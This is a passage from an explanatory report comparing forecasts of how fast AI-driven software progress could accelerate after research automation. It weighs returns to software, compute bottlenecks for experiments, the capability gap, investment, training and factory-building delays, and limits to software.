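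The predicted durations differ partly because the two sides measure r differently. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They double it because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, raise it again for improvements made after training, and then cut it to a median of 1.2, mostly because compute stays fixed and software gets harder to improve. Small changes to these adjustments could move the median across the threshold.

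Two models with the same r can also accelerate at different speeds. Chan and colleagues assume that each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.66 if researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If λ were 0.6, the same r would make each doubling take about 85% as long as the last. Davidson's analysis ranks this penalty for parallel research third, one place above returns to software.

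How far AI labour can replace experiments could matter as much as r, but the evidence about it is weaker. Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of experimental compute to prevent a software-only explosion, while Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could make experiments need less compute. In interviews for AI 2027, researchers guessed that a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40%. This suggests that people can partly make up for fewer experiments, but it doesn't show what a thousand times as many researchers could do with the same chips.

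A mild bottleneck would affect the end of takeoff more than the beginning. In the case with growing compute and r at 1.2, software is improving at almost 30 times its recent rate by the end point. Davidson's example of a mild bottleneck also limits the rate to about 30 times, so progress would slow before reaching that limit, but most of the takeoff could still happen quickly. If the limit were five times, the bottleneck would slow progress almost from the start.

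The capability gap matters mainly before full automation. Davidson's analysis ranks it second in importance, just behind the compute needed to train AGI. That compute requirement also limits how wide the gap can be. When he lowered the median requirement by five orders of magnitude, the 90th percentile for takeoff duration fell from 12.5 years to 6.1. A forecast that starts once AI can do all research leaves out this gap, but it still includes the distance between superhuman research and superhuman ability at everything else.

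Investment is harder to rank because the models treat it differently. None of the seven most important inputs in Davidson's analysis is specific to investment, but he varied investment only through preset growth rates. Even in GATE's more cautious run, investment is far higher than what companies actually invest. Investment could have its largest effect when software progress is just short of sustaining itself, as in the multi-sector case with r at 0.7.

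Delays matter more as progress gets faster. At the end of the illustration with r at 1.2 and growing compute, software doubles about every nine days. At that pace, it would improve nearly 900-fold during a three-month training run.

Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers use some of their software improvements to shorten training. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled, it now has to double six times. This changes their results little. The chance of ten years of progress in one year even rises slightly, from 17% to 19%, possibly because developers can also lengthen training when progress slows.

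Physical delays could be much longer than training runs, so they matter more to integrated models. Greenblatt raises the possibility that very superhuman AI could bypass the existing chip supply chain, for example with nanotechnology. That would greatly shorten the chip loops, but it depends on an unproven technology. Without such a shortcut, the years needed to build a factory limit how soon those loops can affect a fast takeoff.

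Limits to software come last because a short takeoff may end well before AI reaches them. These limits matter more for a distant end point such as superintelligence, and Cunningham and colleagues note that acceleration at one point doesn't guarantee acceleration later. Davidson and Houlden expect a software explosion to last for at least several orders of magnitude, and they describe Erdil and Barnett as sceptical that it would last for more than one. In the illustration with fixed compute and r at 1.2, a tenfold improvement takes about eight months. If software progress stopped there, most of the distance to a superintelligent AI researcher would remain, and developers would need more chips to cover it.
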